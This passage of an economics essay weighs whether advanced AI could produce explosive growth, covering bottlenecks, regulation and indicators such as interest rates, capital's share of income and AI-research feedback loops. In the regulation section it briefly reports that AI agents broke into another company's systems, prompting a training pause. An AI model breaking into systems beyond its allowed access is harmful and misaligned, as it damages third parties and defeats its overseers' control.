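| 25% of tasks stay human, elasticity of one-third | 8 times | 8 |
| Buildings cover all habitable land | 67 times | 16 |
| 10% of tasks stay human, elasticity of 0.5 | 100 times | 18 |
| Energy use equals the sunlight reaching Earth | 1,100 to 10,000 times | 27 to 35 |

The land and energy rows assume that each dollar of output will keep needing as much land and energy as it does now. Building on a tenth of habitable land, rather than all of it, would still allow about seven years of 30% growth. Only the first of the four ceilings is low enough to rule out a full decade at that rate, which is how long Clancy and Besiroglu require explosive growth to last.

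The speed at which people can expand the supply of a scarce resource may limit growth more tightly than the total amount available. Suppose power companies can't increase the energy supply by more than 10% a year, and each dollar of output needs 2% less energy every year. Output can then grow by about 12% a year at most, even if a thousand times as much sunlight is available as anyone uses. Limits on speed threaten forecasts of explosive growth more seriously because they apply from the start.

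Growth may also slow if technology raises productivity by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. The Foundation for American Innovation essay cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that American productivity has risen by roughly the same absolute amount each year, apart from one lasting increase in that amount around 1930. If productivity stands at 100 and AI adds 30 points a year, growth is 30% in the first year but only 7.5% after a decade, when productivity stands at 400. The essay therefore predicts a surge that fades as the economy approaches a new frontier. But Philippon's pattern comes from a period when people did the research, and it doesn't cover growth from building more machine workers with existing technology.

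The essay also argues against relying on numbers of workers, citing Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant labor makes each additional worker worth very little. This would be a serious problem if machine workers multiplied while buildings and equipment did not, but in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, investors build both. The essay's emphasis on institutions is better supported, since migrants from poor countries close at least 40% of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive. This is evidence that a worker's surroundings matter a great deal, but machine workers in the United States would have the same surroundings as those migrants.

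### Experiments, materials and construction

Clancy lists many processes that intelligence can't speed up. Crops take a season to grow, diseases take years to progress, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can see how it fails. A robot may have to learn some jobs as slowly as a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the necessary data and doing the work generates it only at that pace. In 1998, Max More raised the problem of having to wait for experiments.

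Besiroglu replies that a much richer research effort could run many experiments at once. Engineers could launch a hundred different rocket designs together instead of launching one rocket a year and redesigning it after each failure. Better-planned experiments would also reveal more, and simulations could replace some of them. Clancy considers this speculative, and some steps have to come in order. A laboratory can test a hundred drugs at once, but if the trial needs five years to show who survives, it can't use the results to design the next hundred until those five years are over.

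Growth can be fast even when each round of experiments takes years. If each five-year round made a product ten times better, the product would improve by an average of 58% a year. Experiments hold growth down only if there is also a limit on how much researchers can learn from one round. That limit probably differs widely between fields. Chip designers can already test a great deal in simulation, while medical researchers often can't.

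Besiroglu argues that a material such as a rare earth metal is a serious bottleneck only if it is vital to the economy, hard to replace even with much better technology, and so scarce that a great effort could not increase the supply about tenfold. He thinks that people who name specific materials rarely show all three. These conditions are useful for judging the ceiling on growth, but they don't address its speed. A mine that takes ten years to open can hold back growth for that decade even if there is plenty of ore.

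Erdil and Besiroglu find that a delay of a few years between investing in factory equipment and having it working would reduce growth only slightly, as long as the world's stock of equipment could still grow by 30% a year. They note that China's growth has briefly reached 15% a year, so the world would need to build about twice as fast as China did at its peak, but would have AI to help. The Foundation for American Innovation essay objects that China started from a low base, and compares explosive growth at the frontier to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds.

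The comparison with living things in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that physical law would allow much faster construction. But an insect needs little more than food to make another insect, whereas a robot factory needs steel, chips, motors and electricity from many other industries, which would also have to expand. The comparison shows that rapid self-replication is possible, but it doesn't show when engineers could achieve it.

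Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the chance of an unforeseen obstacle. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the start of farming, and one new obstacle, slow population growth, appeared in that time. A simple rule for predicting rare events then gives a 40% chance of another before growth becomes ten times faster. They lower this figure for AI because a growing number of machine workers could produce a burst of growth anyway. Both figures are weakly supported because they rest on a single past case.

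### Regulation and deliberate restraint

Laws already reserve many tasks for people. Doctors, lawyers, architects and plumbers need licenses, new drugs need clinical trials, and builders need planning permission. Clancy expects governments to adapt these rules to AGI eventually, but slowly. A rule that takes ten years to change only causes a delay, but one that permanently keeps people in charge of some tasks works like any other weak link, and the table of elasticities shows how much it would matter.

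Erdil and Besiroglu consider it unlikely that regulation would prevent explosive growth, because the gains from breaking ranks would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. It gave up after workers left anyway and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. A government that restricts AI at home has an easier task than England, which was trying to stop other countries from using the technology. Besiroglu acknowledges that regulation has arguably held back nuclear energy and human genetic engineering.

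Enforcement might also become harder over time. Besiroglu estimates that the cost of training an AI system of a given ability falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $10,000 in ten years. But training is a small part of what explosive growth would require. Running billions of machine workers would take enormous data centers and power stations, which are much easier for a government to find and regulate than a hobbyist's computer.

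Institutions would change greatly even without new laws. The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that present institutions could not survive anything close to 30% growth, so forecasting such growth also means forecasting a change of political regime and widespread violations of property rights. Besiroglu similarly suggests that if human labor lost most of its value, workers would have less political influence and the owners of AI could reshape the rules. Clancy points out that this reasoning already assumes very powerful AI.

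Companies may also slow AI development voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, it said it would halt other training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Erdil and Besiroglu had described this possibility in 2023. If AI became so unsafe that using it did its developers more harm than good, each company would have an interest in slowing down, even without a worldwide agreement.

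Pauses like these delay growth without limiting it. They could make later growth faster if chips kept improving in the meantime. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, machine workers would cost a quarter as much after a five-year pause. Lasting restraint, however, could limit growth. If people decided that AI should never run companies or make important decisions without human approval, that approval would remain a bottleneck however capable the machines became. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if safety problems left 25% of tasks to people and the elasticity were about one-third, explosive growth might well not happen.

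### What people want to buy

People may also want some things only from other people. Computers play better chess than any human, but audiences still watch human champions. Clancy adds concerts, live sports and classroom teaching, and thinks people may insist on human judges and politicians. More capable machines can't remove this kind of bottleneck, because people want a human to do the work.

Erdil and Besiroglu think such preferences cover perhaps 5% to 10% of tasks, with an elasticity of about 0.7. In the table above, these values allow output to rise 2,000-fold to 22,000-fold. They think these preferences are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which seems right given their numbers. But the 5% to 10% is a guess about today's spending, and people who already had every manufactured product they wanted might find many more uses for human attention.

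The Foundation for American Innovation essay goes further and questions whether people could consume so much. A rich person can buy hundreds of cars but drive only one at a time, for at most 24 hours a day. If people could live in virtual worlds, they could enjoy a thousand cars for the price of the electricity, and measured output might even fall. This would put a ceiling on output, though again it is unclear how high. People with $1 million a year, about a hundred times the world average when Davidson made the comparison, still find things to spend money on. Some of those things, such as a house on the best street or a personal staff, are scarce by nature, so not everyone could live as they do.

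Erdil and Besiroglu note that the production of some important goods, such as energy, computer chips or weapons, could still grow explosively even if consumers wanted little more than they have now. Governments might buy these goods, and so might machines if they could own property.

### How the obstacles add up

Clancy doubts that any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth by itself. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", with materials slowing some industries, missing data others, and regulation still others. Industries without such obstacles might improve explosively, but their products would become cheap and make up little of GDP. Some of the added intelligence would also go into contests where rivals' efforts cancel out, such as competing advertising campaigns or patent lawsuits.

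The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar cumulative case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, though he is arguing against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that slow steps hold up the rest of research, that physical resources run short, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. These arguments are a serious problem for forecasts in which one machine rapidly redesigns itself, but less so for forecasts that rely on large numbers of machines with roughly human abilities, because those forecasts don't require an intelligence explosion.

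Obstacles that are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth can together have a substantial chance of preventing it. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, and judged that five were "unlikely" to prevent it and four "very unlikely". If these terms meant, for illustration, 15% and 5%, and the objections were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them was right.

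Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections are correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one of them holds. Most depend on how much a large amount of intelligence can achieve. If it can achieve a great deal, machines will find substitutes for scarce materials, design better experiments and build cheaper robots, and most of the obstacles will shrink together. If it can't, most of them will remain, and weaker economic gains would also make AI easier to regulate. They conclude that giving explosive growth less than a 20% chance is unreasonable once AI can do most or all of the work, which makes Clancy's 10% to 20% slightly too low. Clancy suspects that intelligence is too weak a tool to predict an economy so unlike any on record, and that it may for the same reason be too weak to transform one quickly.

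## Measurements that could tell the two views apart

Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about what would happen once AI could do nearly all work. Nobody can observe that yet, so economists and AI researchers have looked for earlier signs. A sign is useful only if the two views imply different measurements of it, and several popular candidates, including this year's growth rate, distinguish poorly between them.

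### Nordhaus's indicators

The best-known tests come from William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which models an economy where information capital, such as computers and software, improves quickly while the supply of labor stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, scarce labor limits output and growth fades. If it is above 1, the economy relies more and more on the input that improves fastest, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. In his example, where capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

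Nordhaus derived six signs of an economy approaching a singularity and checked them against American data. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab now tracks some of them every month.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor (elasticity above 1) | Unclear | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No, it was slowing | Neutral |
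| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by about half a point a year | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Left out, since the sign could go either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, slowly | Two measures mild, one strong |
| Productivity grows in ways that official figures miss | No | Left out for now |

Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as rejected. Nordhaus extrapolated the two that held up and concluded, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarizes it, that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one reader put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, based on economic arguments of this kind. A commenter in the same discussion objected that the tests use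 a small amount of short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions.

The extrapolation also assumes much of what is in dispute, because it continues the slow rise in capital's share of income in a straight line. On the regime-change view, that trend should change once machines can replace most workers. The forecast of a century therefore applies to a world in which the trend doesn't change.

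The fourth test may even have the wrong sign. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output. The Stanford researchers point out that in a fully automated economy, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output would fall. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on machine workers, in which 30% growth required each dollar of capital to produce about $1.40 of output a year instead of 33 cents, lowering the ratio from 3 to about 0.7. Nordhaus's negative result on this test is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth.

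Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators. For each one, the researchers simulate how it might have moved if its trend had gone flat after 2010. A reading above 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% counts as strong evidence. On July 1, 2026, two indicators were rated strong, four mild and six neutral, and the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, two or three of the twelve would be expected to reach at least "mild" by chance, fewer than the six that did.

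But the two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. They are for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which were rising before modern AI. The method counts a trend's persistence as evidence, so these ratings show only that the old trends have continued, which is compatible with the precedent view.

One of Stanford's additions tests the regime-change view more directly. It measures how each dollar spent on a product is divided between owners of capital and workers across the whole supply chain. Suppose an electronics firm pays 40 cents of each dollar to the owners of its capital, 30 cents to its workers and 30 cents to suppliers, who split it equally between their own capital owners and workers. Capital's total share is 55 cents. If machines could build more machines without human help, that share would approach the full dollar.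 In electronics it is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share among all industries is lower than it was at its peak earlier in the century.

On the regime-change view, capital's share of income should climb towards 100% in the industries that make machines, probably before growth in the whole economy becomes extreme. On the precedent view, some human work always remains, so the share stops rising before reaching 100%. Higher profits also raise capital's share without any automation, so a rising share is not proof of automation. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation of production would both raise growth dramatically and lower labor's share of income, so seeing both changes together would be much stronger evidence for the regime-change view than seeing either alone.

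### Which doubling comes first

Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This definition also works as a test. At present rates, output takes about 23 years to double, so neither kind of doubling has happened, and neither is close.

Two hypothetical growth paths illustrate the test. If the growth rate doubles every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%, the takeoff is slow because output more than doubles over the last four of those years, before it first doubles in a single year. If the growth rate quadruples every year, from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%, the takeoff is fast because output doubles within the final year after growing by only 76% over the previous four. Even in the fast case, growth of 12% and then 48% would still have given a year or two of warning.

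Christiano expects the slow version because, before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly weaker one that already has large economic effects. In comments on Christiano's essay in 2021, Yudkowsky disagreed that a slightly weaker system would have only slightly smaller effects, because a system can have nearly all of its successor's technology and hardly any of its impact. An hour before the uranium pile in Chicago became self-sustaining, it was already close to that point but produced no useful power. He also thought that other obstacles would keep weaker systems from noticeably affecting output. Designing a vaccine already takes little time compared with approving it, so an AI that designs one in an hour instead of a day changes little. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual path until a machine could act without waiting for anyone's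 permission, after which he thought output would no longer be a very meaningful measure.

If Christiano is right, growth will be far above 5% for a few years before the largest changes arrive, which would settle the dispute. Yudkowsky expects no such warning in output, so ordinary growth figures fit his view as well as they fit the precedent view. GDP data from before the event can therefore neither refute his view nor support it, and evidence for it would have to come from what machines can do.

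### Real interest rates

Interest rates depend on what people expect, so they could move years before growth does. The usual formula is a more general version of the rule in Hanson's growth model:

r = p + a × g,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, p is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and a measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Hanson's rule is the case where a is 1. With p at 3% and g at 30%, it gives the 33% mentioned earlier.

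Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if people expected advanced AI to bring rapid growth, real interest rates would rise. They note that fear of extinction would also raise rates, since people save less for a future they do not expect to see. High rates would therefore support the idea that investors expect drastic change, but would not show whether they expect wealth or disaster.

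The formula makes the test look more sensitive than it is, because investors are rarely certain. Suppose everyone expects consumption to grow by 2% a year for five years. For the five years after that, they give some probability to growth of 30% and otherwise expect 2% again. With p at 3% and a at 1, a ten-year bond would then have these yields:

| Chance that investors give to the five fast years | Real yield on a ten-year bond |
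|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 9.7% |
| 100% | 18.6% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the yield by less than a percentage point, which could easily come from government borrowing or a change in monetary policy. The effect is so small because a safe bond is worth most to people in the future where they stay relatively poor, so that future counts for more in the price. (Actual yields on safe bonds are usually well below what this formula gives, so changes in them tell us more than their level.)

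The Stanford tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated it as neutral in an earlier version but had raised the rating to mild by July 2026, commenting that rates were elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. This is good evidence that bond investors as a group do not think explosive growth within ten years is likely. The yield can't distinguish investors who give explosive growth a 10% chance from those who have never considered it, and it doesn't measure expectations for the 2040s. Investors can also be wrong. Heavy borrowing to build data centers would raise rates too, whether or not the data centers led to faster growth.

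### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge named automation of ever higher-level jobs and lasting technological unemployment as signs that would point towards a Singularity, and a plateau in hardware design as a sign that would point away from one.

Automation has clearly reached more skilled work. AI now writes software and makes some research decisions, which in 1993 were secure professional work. But the precedent view predicts this as well. On Clancy's account, machines have been taking over tasks for a century while displaced workers moved to the remaining ones, so only unemployment would tell the two views apart. Firms report little sign of it so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

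Hardware has not leveled off either. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Much of this growth comes from higher spending on chips. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, falling prices account for only about a quarter of the growth, measured in doublings. Vinge's negative symptom concerned the quality of designs, so higher spending could hide it for a while. A plateau in what a dollar of hardware can do would be strong evidence against a Singularity, but continued progress is only weak evidence for one, because computers also improved enormously through decades of 2% growth.

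### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The regime-change view depends on a loop in which AI improves AI, better AI raises output, and output pays for more AI. Each link can be measured separately. The first is the most active, but most of the figures for it come from companies with a commercial interest in them.

| Measurement | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, on itself |
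| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic, on itself |
| Research decisions in which Claude did better than people | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic, on itself |
| Share of research computing that goes to running AI coders at OpenAI | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, on itself |
| Productivity gain from AI, by engineers' own estimate | About 4-fold | Anthropic's survey of its staff |
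| Productivity gain from AI, by technical workers' own estimate | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | Survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI |

Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude was leading. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI is in spending on AI coders, which only indirectly measures what the company gets from them. People are also poor judges of their own speed, and one influential experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 made the engineers who used them less productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high.

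Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. We should expect this when Claude leads 26% of the work. If that work took no time and the staff moved to the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). In this simple model, the pace doubles when AI does half the work and rises tenfold when it does 90%. Anthropic's finding is therefore weak evidence against the first link today, though the same finding at 90% would be a serious problem for the regime-change view.

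Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human staff. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per point of AI capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

They estimate the first factor at 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research inputs have grown about as fast. For capability they use Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective computing power grows 2.7-fold. The middle factor must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

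Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. If researchers had become four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain would be about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. With METR's figures of 1.4 to 2 times, the gain is only 2% to 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

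This conclusion depends on uncertain inputs that could move the threshold up or down. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that run from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold. With the same growth in research inputs, the threshold rises to about 18% at 2.5-fold, which is one estimate for the largest models, and falls to about 7% at 10-fold, below the 9%. But research inputs may have grown faster than threefold, especially since companies began running AI coders on a large scale, and this would raise the threshold. Tadepalli, whose simulations of the same loop came out almost evenly split, finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while all the other inputs together would resolve 24%. AI companies could publish that rate, or at least the computing power used to train recent models.

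Even a loop above the threshold might not speed up economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimize algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI could become extremely good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, while remaining mediocre at messier work. AI research would then accelerate with little effect on GDP. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

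### From code to finished products

AI should show its economic value first in software, because it is good at coding and software doesn't require new factories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that each additional 1% of coding activity led to about 0.25% more releases.

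The gap fits the weak-link account well. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and customers have no more time to use the new programs than they had before. The gap also fits the regime-change view, on which AI has so far automated only one part of the job. On that view, releases should catch up with coding if AI takes over testing, design and support. If releases stay far behind for years while AI becomes able to do all these tasks, something other than AI's abilities is holding them back, and more capable AI would not remove that obstacle.

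AI still plays a small part in work across the economy. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, Americans used generative AI (the kind that writes text and code) in 4.1% of their working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025. About 13% of working-age adults used it every day. If it made people 25% more productive during 5.7% of their hours, output per hour would rise by about 1.4%. Spread over two years, this would add 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

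### Investment

AI's results lead to more AI through investment, which is growing fast. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, in the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026, American investment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in information processing equipment, 9.6% in software and 7.5% in research and development. If all investment grew at such rates for long, the economy would look very different from today's.

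Many of the chips come from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on imported chips, statisticians add $100 million to GDP under investment and subtract the same amount under imports, so GDP does not change. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that a surge in imported chips slowed growth in that quarter. He also reports that data centers were displacing home building, so some of the boom replaced other investment.

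The dot-com investment boom ended without a change in long-run growth. The regime-change view requires AI to earn enough to pay for its own expansion, which it does not yet do. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue at AI companies grows around threefold a year, and faster at some, but outside investors still provide most of the money these companies spend. The present boom therefore shows that investors expect large returns, and those expectations can change quickly. Local opposition also slows construction, and developers canceled at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

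### Productivity and GDP

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second quarter and the fastest in three years, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*. Measured by income instead of output, growth was 4.4%. Business spending on equipment rose at a rate of 21.8%.

This is only one strong quarter. An annual rate describes what would happen if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in three months. At the threshold for explosive growth, it would have grown by 6.8%. The first estimate of the annual rate, four weeks earlier, was 3.4%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows quarterly rates since the start of 2025 that include 0.1%, 4% and 0.2%, so a single high figure means little. Consumer spending, which makes up more than two-thirds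 of the economy, grew by 4.2% and contributed more than half of the growth. AI probably helped here too by raising share prices, which made richer households feel wealthier, but no theory of explosive growth relies on that mechanism.

Productivity would be more informative than total output, because it excludes growth from people working more hours. In July 2026, the Stanford researchers saw no break from recent levels in output per hour or total factor productivity. Fortune (2026), however, quotes a description of a "productivity revival" and an economist at Capital Economics, Stephen Brown, who thought AI was making a large contribution. His evidence was that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell. He thought earlier job cuts probably reflected overhiring during the pandemic, but noted that the cuts had continued as the industry boomed.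 The two readings are compatible, because a real jump in one industry's productivity can have little effect on productivity across the whole economy.

### What GDP leaves out

AI may already be making people much better off in ways that GDP doesn't measure. GDP counts what people pay, so a free chatbot that saves someone an hour adds nothing to it directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied benefits well above the AI companies' revenues.

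Statisticians can also understate growth when prices fall. Suppose households spend $100 on an AI service in each of two years, and its price halves between them. Households receive twice as much in the second year, so real output should rise from $100 to $200 at the first year's prices. If statisticians miss the fall in price, they record no growth. New goods are even harder to measure because they have no earlier price to compare with.

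These gaps can hide only a limited amount of growth. When firms buy AI to make other things, any benefit that the statistics miss at the first stage should appear as higher productivity in whatever those firms sell. Nordhaus looked for such an unexplained rise in industries outside information technology and did not find one. For true growth of 30% to look like 3%, official figures would also have to overstate inflation by about 26 percentage points every year. GDP is therefore a good measure for detecting explosive growth, although mismeasurement could hide an early boost of a percentage point or so.

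### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are much more common than forecasts of how it would affect growth, and people often mistake the first for the second. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2062 when asked in 2020, but in 2032 by April 2026. Someone who accepts the earlier date can still agree with Clancy about growth.

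Growth forecasts depend heavily on the question asked. The economists in the survey that Davidson cited expected per-person growth of about 2.1% a year until 2100, but the organizers had not asked them to consider AI. The 5,000 executives answered a narrower question about AI's effect on their own firms over the next three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. That productivity gain adds less than half a percentage point to growth each year. The executives know their firms well, but they were presumably thinking of AI they could buy soon.

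Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth by 2100, but this is two researchers' judgment on yet another question. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes most of the gap between published estimates to a difference in assumptions. AI researchers usually assume AGI, while most economists study gradual gains from existing systems.

In an August 2025 pilot study, METR asked about the feedback loop more directly. It asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective computing power, which includes better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. These forecasts are about AI's inputs, so they don't show the effect on output. Surveys are most useful when researchers ask people to forecast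 economic growth assuming that AI has reached a given level. Experts in the survey by Karger and colleagues disagreed most about those forecasts.

### Why slow growth now settles so little

Both views predict slow growth while people still do most of the work, so observing it should barely change anyone's estimate of which view is right. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the explosive and permanently bounded paths look almost the same for decades. In Nordhaus's example, the conditions for explosive growth were present from the first year, but growth still took about 70 years to become explosive.

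Slow growth counts against forecasts of faster growth by a specific date. At its standard settings, Epoch AI's model puts world growth at 23% in 2027, which would require a very large change within months. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, growth in income per person passes 6% by 2030. If American income per person is still growing by 2% then, that scenario will be wrong, but the result won't count against their slower one.

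The table applies the same standard to each measurement.

| Measurement | Expected on the precedent view | Expected on the regime-change view | Latest reading | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP and productivity growth | Close to trend | Close to trend until machines do most work, then far above it | US GDP up 4.3% in one quarter, at an annual rate; no break in productivity by July 2026 | Poorly now, decisively after near-full automation |
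| Capital's share of all income | Slow rise or none | Rises towards 100% as growth accelerates | Rising on its old trend | Poorly unless growth rises too |
| Capital's share down the supply chain in electronics | Stalls well below 100% | Approaches 100% | Flat or slightly falling | Fairly well |
| Order of doublings of world output | No four-year doubling | Four-year doubling first (Christiano) or no warning (Yudkowsky) | Neither has happened | Decisively, but late |
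| Ten-year real interest rates | Usual range | Many points higher once investors expect explosive growth | Elevated, within historical range | Well for confident expectations, poorly for a 10% chance |
| Lasting technological unemployment | No | Likely, if machines replace most workers | Nine in ten executives report no effect on jobs | Fairly well, but late |
| Hardware progress | May level off | Continues | Continues, mostly through higher spending | Only a plateau would tell us much |
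| Pace of AI research | Unimportant tasks speed up and the rest hold it back | Multiplies as AI's share nears 100% | 26% of work led by AI, no sustained doubling (Anthropic on itself) | Poorly at 26%, well at 90% |
| Strength of the AI research loop | No firm prediction | Passes the threshold and stays there | About 9% per point against the 15% needed, from self-reported gains | Fairly well for AI progress, poorly for GDP |
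| Software releases compared with coding | Gap persists | Gap closes as AI takes over the other tasks | Coding up by as much as 180%, releases by 30% | Fairly well over several years |
| AI investment | A boom that fades | Keeps growing out of AI's own earnings | Information equipment up 37.4% at an annual rate, outside investors paying for most AI company spending | Poorly until AI pays for itself |
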